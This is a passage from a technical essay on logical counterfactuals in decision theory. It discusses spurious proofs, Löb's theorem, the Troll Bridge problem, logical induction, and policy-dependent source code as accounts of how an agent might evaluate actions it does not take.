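Schwarz's question about A's other outputs is hard to answer because mathematics doesn't determine what else would change if one of its results were different. A logical counterfactual is a conditional whose "if" clause contradicts a mathematical fact in this way.

A() is what program A returns on its fixed input, and U() is the number of dollars A ends up with. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, which lets them prove in PA what a program returns by following it one step at a time. If A returns 10, PA proves that A() = 10 and so refutes A() = 5.

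In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. Suppose that A() = 5. Then "A() = 5 or A becomes a millionaire" is true, because its first half is. But PA proves that A() isn't 5, so the second half must be true. We could reach any other conclusion the same way. PA therefore proves "if A() = 5, then U() = 5", but also "if A() = 5, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 5, then U() = 1,000,000".

Yet some conclusions from a mathematical falsehood seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If P equalled NP, the codes that protect internet traffic would fail, and this conditional would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. "If P equalled NP, the moon would be made of cheese" seems wrong with or without the proof. A needs to distinguish in the same way between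 the claim that the 5 would yield 5 dollars and the claim that it would yield a fortune.

### Whether an impossible supposition can have false consequences

Lewis's theory makes no such distinction, since it counts every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part as true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this result in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. He argues that the truth of "if P were so, Q would be so" should depend only on which possible worlds make P true and which of those also make Q true. If P is impossible, both sets of worlds are empty, whatever Q is, so the conditionals that begin with P are either all true or all false. "If P were so, P would be so" is surely true, so they are all true.

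Opponents of Williamson's view often rely on an example from Daniel Nolan. Suppose Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible. Most people would say that sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and that "they would have cared" is false. Williamson thinks these people are applying a rule of thumb that works for ordinary conditionals but fails here. He also denies that his view makes such conditionals useless. For example, if you aren't sure whether Plato and Socrates were the same man, and someone you trust tells you that if they were, 2 + 2 would be 5, you learn that they were different men.

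That may be the right account of English, but it doesn't help A. By the same method, A could learn from "if A took the 5, 2 + 2 would be 5" that it won't take the 5, but not how much money the 5 would bring.

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends the ordinary answer about Hobbes by adding impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones. In its theory, "if P were so, Q would be so" is true when Q holds in every world that is like ours except that P holds. If P is impossible, those worlds are impossible too. At an impossible world, the theory assigns truth or falsehood to each sentence directly, so P can hold there without everything else holding. For example, there can be a world where Hobbes squares the circle and the children don't care. Under an optional rule, only possible worlds count when P is possible, which leaves ordinary counterfactuals as they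 were.

Allowing impossible worlds weakens the logic of counterfactuals. Normally, if a counterfactual supposition leads to Q, it also leads to whatever follows logically from Q. Berto and colleagues give this up for impossible suppositions, since otherwise "if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining" would be true. Williamson objects that mathematicians rely on such steps. To show that there is no largest prime, they may say that if p were the largest, p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it, and also composite, because it is bigger than p. Berto and colleagues reply that we can still validly reject a supposition because it would lead to something false. But the two statements about p! + 1 must also be true in their theory, and whether they are depends on which impossible worlds count.

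The same gap matters for A. The rules allow a model of this kind where the relevant impossible worlds all give A 5 dollars, and another where they all give it nothing. So impossible worlds explain how "the 5 would yield nothing" could be false, but A would need another way to find out that it is false.

### An agent that relies on proofs

One way to try to avoid choosing among impossible worlds is to rely on what PA can prove about each action. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with a proof-searching version of A. The two programs are:

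```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The arrow is the "if … then" of elementary logic. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though the design seems to guard against this by first requiring a proof that the 5 pays more.

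The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA can prove P". Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if PA can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", then PA can prove P. This is surprising because the statement seems too modest to establish anything, but PA can prove it only for those sentences P that it can prove anyway.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Suppose L has a proof. Then PA can prove "if L has a proof, then P". It can also check the proof of L, so it can prove that L has one, and therefore prove P. This shows that if L has a proof, so does P. We assumed that PA can prove "if P has a proof, then P", so PA can prove "if L has a proof, then P", which is equivalent to L. So L has a proof, and therefore so does P.

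For the agent, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds it. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. U() is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
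6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

The agent finds this proof and takes the 5. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length covers step 2 when the search is finite.

P is true, and the agent has made no logical error. Its mistake was to treat "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as information about the 10 dollar bill. This conditional is a spurious counterfactual, meaning that it is true only because the agent doesn't take the action it mentions, and it misleads the agent about that action. The agent can't correct the mistake by thinking more, because the proof is valid, or by experience, because it never takes the 10.

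A spurious proof could also come from someone else. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and takes whatever action it shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give the agent a valid but spurious proof. The agent makes no mistake in checking the proof, which is valid because the agent obeys it.

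### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the 5 when it finds a certain proof and takes the 10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what the two bills yield and take the better bill. Its choice would depend on which proofs it found first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because U's code is so simple that very short proofs show that each bill yields its face value.

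This works only while the environment is simple. We could replace U with a program that provably gives the same results but is much harder to analyse. The genuine proofs would then be long, but a spurious proof needn't get any longer, because it relies on the agent's own choice without analysing the environment.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows exactly how the order matters. UDT, or updateless decision theory, evaluates whole policies by supposing that the agent's algorithm follows them. In the paper's model, the agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will stop. Since a search for a proof is a program, the oracle can tell the agent whether a proof exists. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that provably follows from the action in PA.

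Suppose the list for the 10 starts with 0, and the list for the 5 starts with 5. If PA could prove that the agent won't take the 10, it could also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent would then record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and take the 5. So if PA could prove that the agent won't take the 10, the agent wouldn't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this, and the agent loses 5 dollars because of the order of the entries in the lists.

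### Doing whatever one can prove one won't do

The best-known repair is a rule that Vladimir Nesov suggested. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that uses it:

1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

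Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe" because the agent threatens to take any action it is proved not to take.

When this agent is offered the two bills, PA proves from U's code alone that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the 10 yields 0, it would have proved two different payoffs for the same action, and so would have proved that the agent doesn't take the 10. The first rule would then make the agent take the 10, and PA would have proved something false. This can't happen as long as PA proves only truths, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the 10.

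The agent also does well in Newcomb's problem. The environment's code runs A() once to decide whether to fill the closed box and again to work out the payoff. PA can prove from this that taking one box yields 1,000,000 dollars and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one. It doesn't need to be told that the predictor is running a copy of its code. Slepnev points out that the agent would still succeed if someone scrambled the environment's code, as long as PA could prove that the scrambled version was equivalent.

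We know that this agent takes the 10 because we trust that PA proves only truths, but PA itself can't prove it. An ordinary program has a finite run that can be checked step by step in PA, whereas this agent consults an oracle whose answers PA can't always prove. "The agent takes the 5" is therefore false but consistent with PA. By a standard theorem of logic, there are mathematical structures that obey all of PA's axioms and in which the agent takes the 5, and in every one of them it ends up with 5 dollars. These structures supply the counterfactual for the oracle agent that branches were supposed to supply for A, and they give the right payoff. They are strange, though, because in all of them the agent takes the 5 under the first rule, after PA has apparently "proved" that it wouldn't.

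Benson-Tilsen shows that agents that go down lists of payoffs can't avoid something like Nesov's rule. The only search order guaranteed to find the best action puts the best conceivable payoff first on every list. If PA could prove that such an agent wouldn't take the 10, it could also prove that the 10 yielded the best conceivable payoff. The agent would then choose an action that seemed to have this payoff. It would either take the 10 after all or take something else that PA had wrongly connected with the best payoff, and in both cases PA would have proved a falsehood.

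This is an achievement, but Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with it. The agent succeeds by undermining its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to translate into probabilities, and no physical machine can contain a halting oracle. Slepnev's earlier agent did without one by limiting the length of its proofs, but the limit was arbitrary and unrelated to the problem the agent faced.

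### Two formalisations and their failures

Soares and Fallenstein compare two ways of making logical counterfactuals precise. The first, used in functional decision theory, fixes the value of the algorithm's output in a graph that someone has to supply. A general method for drawing the graph would have to identify the agent's algorithm even when the other player has disguised it or written it in a different programming language. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and other programs correlated with the agent that don't contain a copy of it.

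The second formalisation handles all this through proof search. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, checks whether PA can prove that some action leads to each one, and returns the first action for which there is a proof. In the dilemma between identical programs, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The procedure finds no proof for 3, because cooperating can't yield 3 and, if it defected, the other machine would defect as well. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. Any such proof has to establish that the two machines run equivalent programs, so the procedure never has to look for copies separately.

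When this procedure evaluates its own options, it avoids spurious proofs, since starting with the best outcome has the same effect as Nesov's rule. It can fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and we ask which action is best for a program that always outputs Low. PA can prove that this program doesn't output Med, so it can prove "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

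In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and how complicated a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose High. But a programmer who found such a program in an old machine might reasonably want to know what High would have earned. The procedure can't reliably give the answer, even though it is obvious from the payoffs.

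The agent also loses a simple game against a human in which each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the agent is a powerful predictor, so the human writes 9. The agent proves that the human has written 9, so the best it can do is write 1. The agent's ability to predict the human costs it money, even though no spurious proof is involved.

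Instead of asking what follows if A() = 5, we could ask what the environment would return if we replaced A with a program that simply outputs 5. This replacement is possible, and it avoids the self-reference that makes Löb's theorem a problem. Benson-Tilsen agrees that it gives the right payoffs when the environment responds only to the agent's output. But we have to know where the agent is. If the environment also contains a disguised copy of A, we have to decide whether to replace that too. If we replace only one, we get the causal decision theorist's answer. To replace both, we need a way to find copies, which the proof search was meant to give us.

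### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats even agents designed to avoid spurious proofs. *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, the payoffs are:

- 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
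- 0 if the agent doesn't cross.

The agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove for each action and takes the better action. Mathematicians have very good reasons to think PA is consistent, so a program that simply crossed would get 10. The agent doesn't cross, because PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can prove that staying yields 0, so it would cross only if it had also proved that crossing yields at least 0.
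4. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something the agent does, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
6. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

We could excuse the agent's decision not to cross. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so an agent that acts only on proofs could never establish that the bridge was safe. The agent's reasoning is harder to excuse. It ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

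An agent that can take risks does no better. Suppose it gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and normally takes the action with the higher expected payoff. To keep its probabilities well defined, it uses a version of Nesov's rule and crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Now suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. Crossing can't have had the higher expected payoff, so the agent must have crossed because of the rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again implies that PA does prove that crossing yields −10.

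The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion cost a millionth of a dollar and a safe crossing paid $10, the agent would still refuse to cross. It is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed, so it gives the reward for a safe crossing no weight.

Random exploration doesn't help, because crossing on a coin toss is also crossing for a bad reason, which the troll can punish. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent that crosses for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. A simple trial-and-error learner that starts out optimistic would keep crossing, because it doesn't reason about proofs.

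This threatens the earlier repairs because they all make each action possible in the same way. In the structures where the oracle agent takes the 5, it does so because PA has apparently proved something false. This did no harm in the problem with the bills, where the 5 is worth 5 dollars whether or not the agent is sane. The troll makes the payoff depend on the agent's sanity, so the repairs give the wrong answer, as cosmic rays did for the agent that always went left. *Troll Bridge* calls this a catch-22 because agents need something like Nesov's rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule exposes them to a different kind of bad proof.

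One reader defended the agent by restating its reasoning in a way that sounds sensible: if I crossed, I must have proved that crossing was a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. This is a good inference for an onlooker, since anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. The reply in the discussion compares the agent to a chess player, who should work out where a move leads before deciding whether it is a blunder. A player who assumes that only a fool would make the move, and that a fool would play badly afterwards, may therefore reject a winning move. I think the objection and the reply are both right, because the first is about what an onlooker should expect and the second is about how the agent should choose. Like Fernandes's fly-swatter, the agent has used an onlooker's evidence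 to make its own choice.

Eisenstat's problem was originally a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that we can recognise genuine logical counterfactuals by the length of their proofs. On this conjecture, if PA proves both "if P then Q" and "if P then not Q", the one with the much shorter proof is genuine. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof, no longer than some limit n, that action 1 yields 10.

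No such proof exists within the limit, so the agent takes action 2. PA can prove this by running the agent, and then "if the agent took action 1, it would get 10" follows trivially. But that proof has to be longer than n. PA also has a proof that action 1 yields 0, whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. For a large n, the conjecture therefore gives the wrong conditional.

The short proof starts from the assumption that the agent takes action 1, which implies that its search succeeded. This inference runs backwards from the action to its cause. Pearl's method prevents such inferences by cutting the arrows that lead into the action, but according to the counterexample, logic has no good equivalent of cutting an arrow.

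### Uncertainty about mathematics

A person who has not worked out the trillionth digit of π can reasonably give each digit a probability of one in ten, although nine of the ten are mathematically impossible. If A can treat its own output the same way, then "A() = 5" is an open hypothesis rather than a known contradiction while A is still running. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow it because the theory assumes agents are logically omniscient.

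Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed logical induction in 2016 as a way to manage such beliefs. It assigns prices between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements, as in a betting market, and revises them as it does more computation. Any efficient program can act as a trader, and the prices must be set so that no trader with a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits. A trader that detected a pattern in the outputs of some family of programs could profit from prices that didn't reflect it, so the prices come to reflect it, often long before anyone has run the programs.

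For A, this replaces the impossible supposition with an ordinary conditional probability. The method can also represent partial connections that are awkward to draw in a graph. If A assigns a high probability to another program matching its output, supposing A() = 5 raises the probability that the other program also returns 5.

A well-defined probability can still be a bad guide. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is only 95 per cent sure it faces the two bills can go through the usual spurious proof within that 95 per cent. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested giving every agent a tiny chance of acting at random and seeing which payoffs become nearly certain as that chance shrinks. Slepnev replied that this would work as intended only if the agent's copies shared their random choices, which isn't realistic in a dilemma between separate machines.

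The Troll Bridge problem also affects agents of this kind. Some readers doubted that Löb's theorem applied to them, because the theorem is about systems at least as strong as PA and an agent with limited time can prove only finitely many things. *Troll Bridge* answers that the agent only needs to find the argument and believe what it has proved. An agent whose beliefs followed its proofs less strictly might avoid the problem, but *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) finds this unprincipled, because improving the agent's reasoning would then make its decisions worse.

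That post favors separating what an agent expects *if* it crosses from what it would infer on *learning* that it had crossed. Suppose the agent's counterfactual estimate for crossing is 10, but it has proved that crossing yields −10. If the estimate doesn't have to follow the proof, the agent still crosses because crossing looks good. The troll then has no reason to blow up the bridge, so the agent gets 10. A proof of disaster would therefore no longer bring about the disaster, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof never appears. In the real situation, the agent's estimate and its inference can both be 10.

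This gets the agent across the bridge, but only because we gave it the right estimate at the start. The post compares counterfactuals to probabilities. Probability theory requires a person's beliefs to fit together but mostly leaves open which beliefs they start with, and counterfactuals might have similar rules. One plausible rule is that a counterfactual about an action has to come true if the agent takes that action. An agent could then test its estimates by trying actions, at least where a mistake wouldn't be disastrous. However, the rule doesn't constrain counterfactuals about actions the agent never takes, and the post doesn't construct a full set of rules that would give the right answer for those.

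Vladimir Nesov's rule and logical induction both start with the agent's mathematics and treat the physical world as secondary. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism treats the two together (interview in Filan, 2022, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*). Each hypothesis covers both the physical world and what various programs, including the agent's own, return. The possibilities the agent starts with therefore include different outputs from its own program, so it can compare policies without adding a contradiction to what it knows. It judges each policy by its worst case, like the infra-Bayesian agent that did well in Newcomb's problem.

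The theory also needs a test for whether the physical world is running a given program. Roughly, the world is running the program if it would have been different had the program's output been different. This would distinguish a computer running A from a rock that happens to have "10" written on it. But the test works only if the hypothesis already connects different outputs with different physical worlds. The quantum state of our universe can't supply that connection, since A's code produces the same output in every branch.

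## Uncertainty, conditional probability and different source code

"A takes the 5" contradicts a mathematical fact, but A doesn't know this while it is still running. That ignorance may be all A needs to compare its actions. If it leaves both actions open, A can consider each without supposing anything it knows to be false. Jessica Taylor, who has worked on these problems at MIRI, used to hold a view of this kind. Taylor later came to prefer another view, which also doesn't require an impossible world. On that view, A would have had different source code if it had taken the 5.

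### Open until the program finishes

A planner doesn't know its own choice until it has searched. *Possibility and Could-ness* compares this ignorance to uncertainty about a coin that has already landed. The coin shows either heads or tails, and "fifty-fifty" describes only the knowledge of someone who hasn't looked. Similarly, "A might take the 5" describes what A knows partway through its run.

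A program in this position can even reason safely from premises that are mostly false. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a program that proves conditionals of the form "if I return this, I get that much" and then returns the output with the highest payoff. Most of the "if" parts are false, because the program returns only one output. But returning that output makes its "if" part true, so the program must receive the payoff it proved. It also cannot derive a contradiction from the false premises. If it could, it would prove that some output brings an enormous payoff and return that output, which would make the premise true and arithmetic inconsistent.

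The guarantee covers only the output the program chooses. The program can still undervalue the outputs it rejects, which is how spurious counterfactuals lead to bad choices.

*Possibility and Could-ness* also warns that "could" has two similar meanings. Someone who could have a heart attack at any time is at risk of one, whereas someone who could have one whenever they wanted to would have a strange kind of control. A's ignorance of its output makes the 5 possible in the first sense, but A can't infer from that ignorance what would happen if it took the 5.

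The 5 also stops being possible in that sense for anyone who learns enough. Suppose an auditor with a faster computer runs A's code and finds that it returns "10" before A has finished. The 5 is still possible for A, but not for the auditor. If A later reruns its own code, the 5 stops being possible for A too. Taylor thinks this is a sort of relativism that makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choices. If a badly written program takes the 5, its owner will want to say that it could have had 10 dollars, but by this standard it couldn't, because the owner has read the code and knows that it returns "5".

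The owner needs the comparison to decide whether the program is worth repairing, even if whoever knows more is right that the program never had a second option. People make such comparisons about programs they understand completely. Someone who knows exactly what a noughts-and-crosses program will play can still work out what would have happened if it had played in the corner, because the rules of the game give a result for every legal move. That answer doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. The owner can do the same with the two bills, but only after deciding whether any copies and predictions of the program would have been different too.

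### Conditionals without counterfactual facts

Taylor called the earlier view "counterfactual nonrealism". On this view, an agent takes a series of actions and gets a series of observations, and there is no further fact about what would have happened otherwise. The agent can still use conditionals such as "if I take the 10, I will have 10 dollars" while it is deciding, but they are no longer useful once it knows what it will do.

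Philosophers have long disagreed about how these conditionals relate to counterfactuals. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, asks how "if she catches the four o'clock train, she will be here by five" relates to the claim that she would have been here by five if she had caught it. Elementary logic treats the first as a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Anyone who accepts this must say, as Lewis did, that the second is a different and stronger claim. Taylor's nonrealist keeps the material conditional and does without the stronger claim.

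Material conditionals are awkward for an agent that deals in probabilities. Let B be "A takes the 5" and O be "A becomes a millionaire". The material conditional "if B then O" fails only when B is true and O is false, so

P(if B then O) = 1 − P(B) + P(O and B).

Suppose A gives itself a 1 per cent chance of taking the 5 (B) and is sure that the 5 wouldn't make it a millionaire (O). The material conditional "if B, then O" has a probability of 0.99, because A probably won't take the 5. The conditional probability P(O given B) is 0, which is what A needs. As A becomes surer of taking the 10, the probability of the material conditional approaches 1, while P(O given B) stays at 0 until P(B) reaches 0 and the ratio becomes 0/0.

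Taylor's nonrealist looks for conditionals that are certain rather than probable. This avoids the problem above, but the agent still has to handle spurious counterfactuals, probably with something like Nesov's rule. Taylor agrees that such rules have trouble with the Troll Bridge problem.

Demski proposes a test for whether someone is really a nonrealist. On this test, a real counterfactual can be true or false whether or not its "if" part holds. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for 100 dollars if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin lands heads, "If the coin landed tails, the agent pays" is automatically true as a material conditional, and the probability of paying given tails is undefined, so a nonrealist can use either. But "the agent's program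 returns 'pay' on the input 'tails'" could still be true or false. Demski concludes that anyone who treats the agent as a function of its observations has already accepted some real counterfactuals.

Taylor replies that what a program returns on an input it never received is an ordinary mathematical fact. This seems right, because A's code determines what A would do if offered a 10 and a 1, even if nobody ever makes the offer. The reply also limits the nonrealism to suppositions that contradict mathematics, such as that a program returned a different output on the input it received.

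Demski and Garrabrant object that calling counterfactuals subjective inventions "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do *something* in the real world when they make decisions. A nonrealist can say that good conditionals are the ones that lead to good choices, but experience doesn't test conditionals about actions the agent never takes.

### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

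Conditional probabilities are the natural replacement for material conditionals. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how an agent could use them over a series of choices. The agent has a probability model of its environment and its own future actions. A hidden state of the environment can affect both what the agent does and what happens to it.

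The model has to give every action a positive probability to avoid dividing by zero. Everitt and colleagues admit that this conflicts with their assumption that the agent's policy is deterministic. An agent like A would have to stay uncertain about its own output, though its code gives no reason for that uncertainty.

Everitt and colleagues then find that evidential decision theory splits into two versions, depending on whether the agent treats only its next action or its whole future policy as evidence about the hidden state. Their example extends the one about the infection that makes people fonder of cats. The agent may meet a kitten later, but first it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Neither version of the agent would pet the kitten, but the one that conditions on its policy takes this as a sign of good health and stays at home, while the one that conditions on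 its next action sees the doctor. A causal decision theorist sees the doctor and pets any kitten that turns up, which they count as the best result. Causal decision theory doesn't split in this way because it never treats the agent's own actions as evidence.

A plan alone can be evidence of health. Suppose that half of all agents have the parasite and that half, independently, will meet a kitten. Infected agents would pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. The plan "don't pet" fits every history in which the agent either meets no kitten or meets one and doesn't pet it. These histories have a total probability of 0.6 for an infected agent and 0.9 for a healthy one, so conditioning on the plan lowers the chance of infection from 50 per cent to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40 per cent.

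Histories without a kitten fit any plan about kittens, so this way of conditioning on a policy works like conditioning on a material conditional. Demski thinks that material conditionals are the wrong thing to condition on, and uses a "happy dance problem" to show it. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 probability of receiving some money, and thinks it would dance for joy with probability 0.1 if it did. The plan "if I get the money, I dance" is consistent with getting no money (probability 0.5) and with getting money and dancing (probability 0.05). Conditioning on the plan therefore lowers the probability of money from 0.5 to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, as if planning to dance made the money less likely.

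Taylor answers that the agent should already know about the money by the time it considers dancing. That works for an agent that decides one step at a time, but an agent that compares whole policies in advance has to evaluate the dance before it knows about the money. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that an agent could make rain seem unlikely by planning to do something improbable if it rained. They reply that their theory allows only plans the agent would carry out, and that once it rained the agent would abandon most such plans for something better. This reply doesn't apply to the dance, which may well be the best response to the money and only looks improbable in the agent's model of itself.

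Using conditional probabilities can also lead an agent to avoid information. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. Both evidential agents refuse to look. If they didn't look, they would take only the closed box, but after seeing its contents they would take both boxes, because their choice would no longer be evidence about what was inside.

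### Conditional probability without the ratio

The requirement that every action have a positive probability comes from defining conditional probability as a ratio. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that we should treat conditional probability as basic instead. Suppose someone picks a number evenly at random between 0 and 1. The probability of getting exactly 0.5 is zero, yet given that the number is 0.5, it is certainly less than 0.6.

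Demski suggests treating actions in the same way. A could then be certain of taking the 10 and still hold that P(5 dollars given that A takes the 5) is 1. The familiar rule

P(O and B) = P(O given B) × P(B)

still holds, because it says only that 0 = 1 × 0.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses this approach for an agent that learns about causes by acting and observing. She starts with a full set of conditional probabilities, so she can update even on an event to which she gave probability zero. She doesn't use that event to choose her action, and it matters only if it happens. A, however, needs the conditional probability in order to choose, even though the event will never happen.

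The rule does not explain where the number comes from, since a conditional probability of 0 for the 5 dollars also satisfies it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) obtains the number as a limit. In the earlier dilemma, two copies of a program each get 2 if both cooperate, and a copy that defects alone gets 3. If both are certain to cooperate, we can replace this certainty with a model in which both defect with a small probability ε and otherwise both cooperate. Given that one copy defects, the other defects with probability ε/ε = 1. This probability stays at 1 however small ε becomes, so each copy expects to lose by defecting.

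But suppose we introduce the doubt differently, so that with probability ε this copy alone defects. Then, given that it defects, the other copy cooperates with probability 1, and defecting looks profitable. Both models approach the same certainty as ε shrinks to zero, so the answer in the limit depends on what we assumed about how a deviation would happen. The answer for the agent that always went left likewise depended on the assumption that only damaged agents go right.

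Meulemans and colleagues give their agents a separate probability distribution over the worlds that could have existed, which an agent uses when its ordinary model gives an action zero probability. This distribution encodes which agents resemble each other, perhaps because they share genes or because a designer made an AI play against itself. The researchers interpret the agent as inferring that, if it took the action, it would have to be in a different universe from the actual one.

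Experience can sometimes replace part of what the designer has to supply. In one of their examples, two copies play the dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is a copy rather than an independent program. Every round in which they make the same move is evidence that the other is a copy. If they start with a probability of 0.2, they defect until the chance that an independent program would have defected every time falls below 0.25, and from then on they cooperate. If that chance never falls so low, they always defect.

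*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that counterfactual estimates should match conditional ones, using a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept even though together they lose it money. Suppose an agent expects some quantity X to be 0 given that it acts, but also thinks that X would be 10 if it acted. Beforehand, we pay it 1 dollar to promise us X dollars, with the deal cancelled if it doesn't act. When it is deciding, we offer to sell it X dollars for 9 dollars if it acts, which makes acting look more attractive. If it acts, the two payments of X cancel out and it has lost 8 dollars. This is a good reason to bring the two estimates together for actions that the agent sometimes takes. The argument doesn't apply to an action that the agent never takes, because the bets never come into effect.

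Demski thinks that an agent that treats conditional probabilities as basic could solve the five-and-ten problem and also cross the Troll Bridge. But if the agent has proved that crossing leads to disaster, the multiplication rule lets it keep expecting 10 from crossing only if crossing has probability zero. If crossing had any positive probability, so would "the agent crosses and the bridge survives", which the agent has proved false. The agent must therefore be prepared either to break the rule or to cross while certain that it won't cross.

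### A different program in a consistent world

Taylor's later view starts with a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and then simulates the code and finds that it returns X. The robot remembers thinking that it could take Y. Imagining that it took Y with the same code leads to a contradiction, because that code returns X. Taylor thinks the mistake is to keep the code the same. A policy gives an action for every possible history of observations, and one piece of code can't produce two policies. So a robot that took Y would have had different code and would have seen different code when it looked.

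Taylor calls this "policy-dependent source code". If program A had taken the 5, its code would have been a different program, B, and it would have read B instead of A. This doesn't contradict arithmetic, because B does return "5". *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes a similar point about choices in general. Everything in the real world led to the actual action, so a world with a different action must already have been different.

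Taylor's view gives up a standard assumption about learning agents, that what an agent observes can depend only on what it did earlier, because what A sees when it reads its code depends on what it will do afterwards. Taylor compares reading one's own code to learning what a predictor has forecast. An agent comparing policies in Newcomb's problem imagines the forecast changing with the policy, and A likewise imagines its code changing with the policy.

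The agent therefore has to set aside some of what it knows, including the fact that it has read A's code and not B's. Demski asked how much it should set aside. If it also ignored its mathematical reasoning, there would be no reason to trust its beliefs about which programs produce which policies. Taylor answered that it should ignore its observations but keep its mathematical reasoning.

This approach makes spurious proofs harmless. A proof that A takes the 10 starts from A's code, but in the world where the machine takes the 5, it runs different code. A can therefore evaluate taking the 5 even after proving that its own code returns "10", and it doesn't need Nesov's rule. It is less clear whether the approach handles the Troll Bridge. If the imagined program is A with an added instruction to cross regardless, the troll might count that instruction as a bad reason for crossing.

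If the machine had run B, its programmer would have written B, so something about how the program came to be written would have been different. Taylor says that the explanation for that difference eventually ends in different initial conditions, different laws, different random events, or different facts about which agent one is. Physical alternatives therefore have a role, but earlier than the moment of choice. Suppose the programmer had used a quantum coin to decide between writing A and writing B. In branches with half the total weight, a working machine would then run B correctly and take the 5.

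These branches are much better alternatives than ones with a hardware fault, because nothing in them has malfunctioned. They don't refute the earlier argument against branches, because that argument required the same program to run in each branch and Taylor drops that requirement. The result resembles rewinding to what Fernandes calls a branchpoint, except that Taylor uses it to compare policies.

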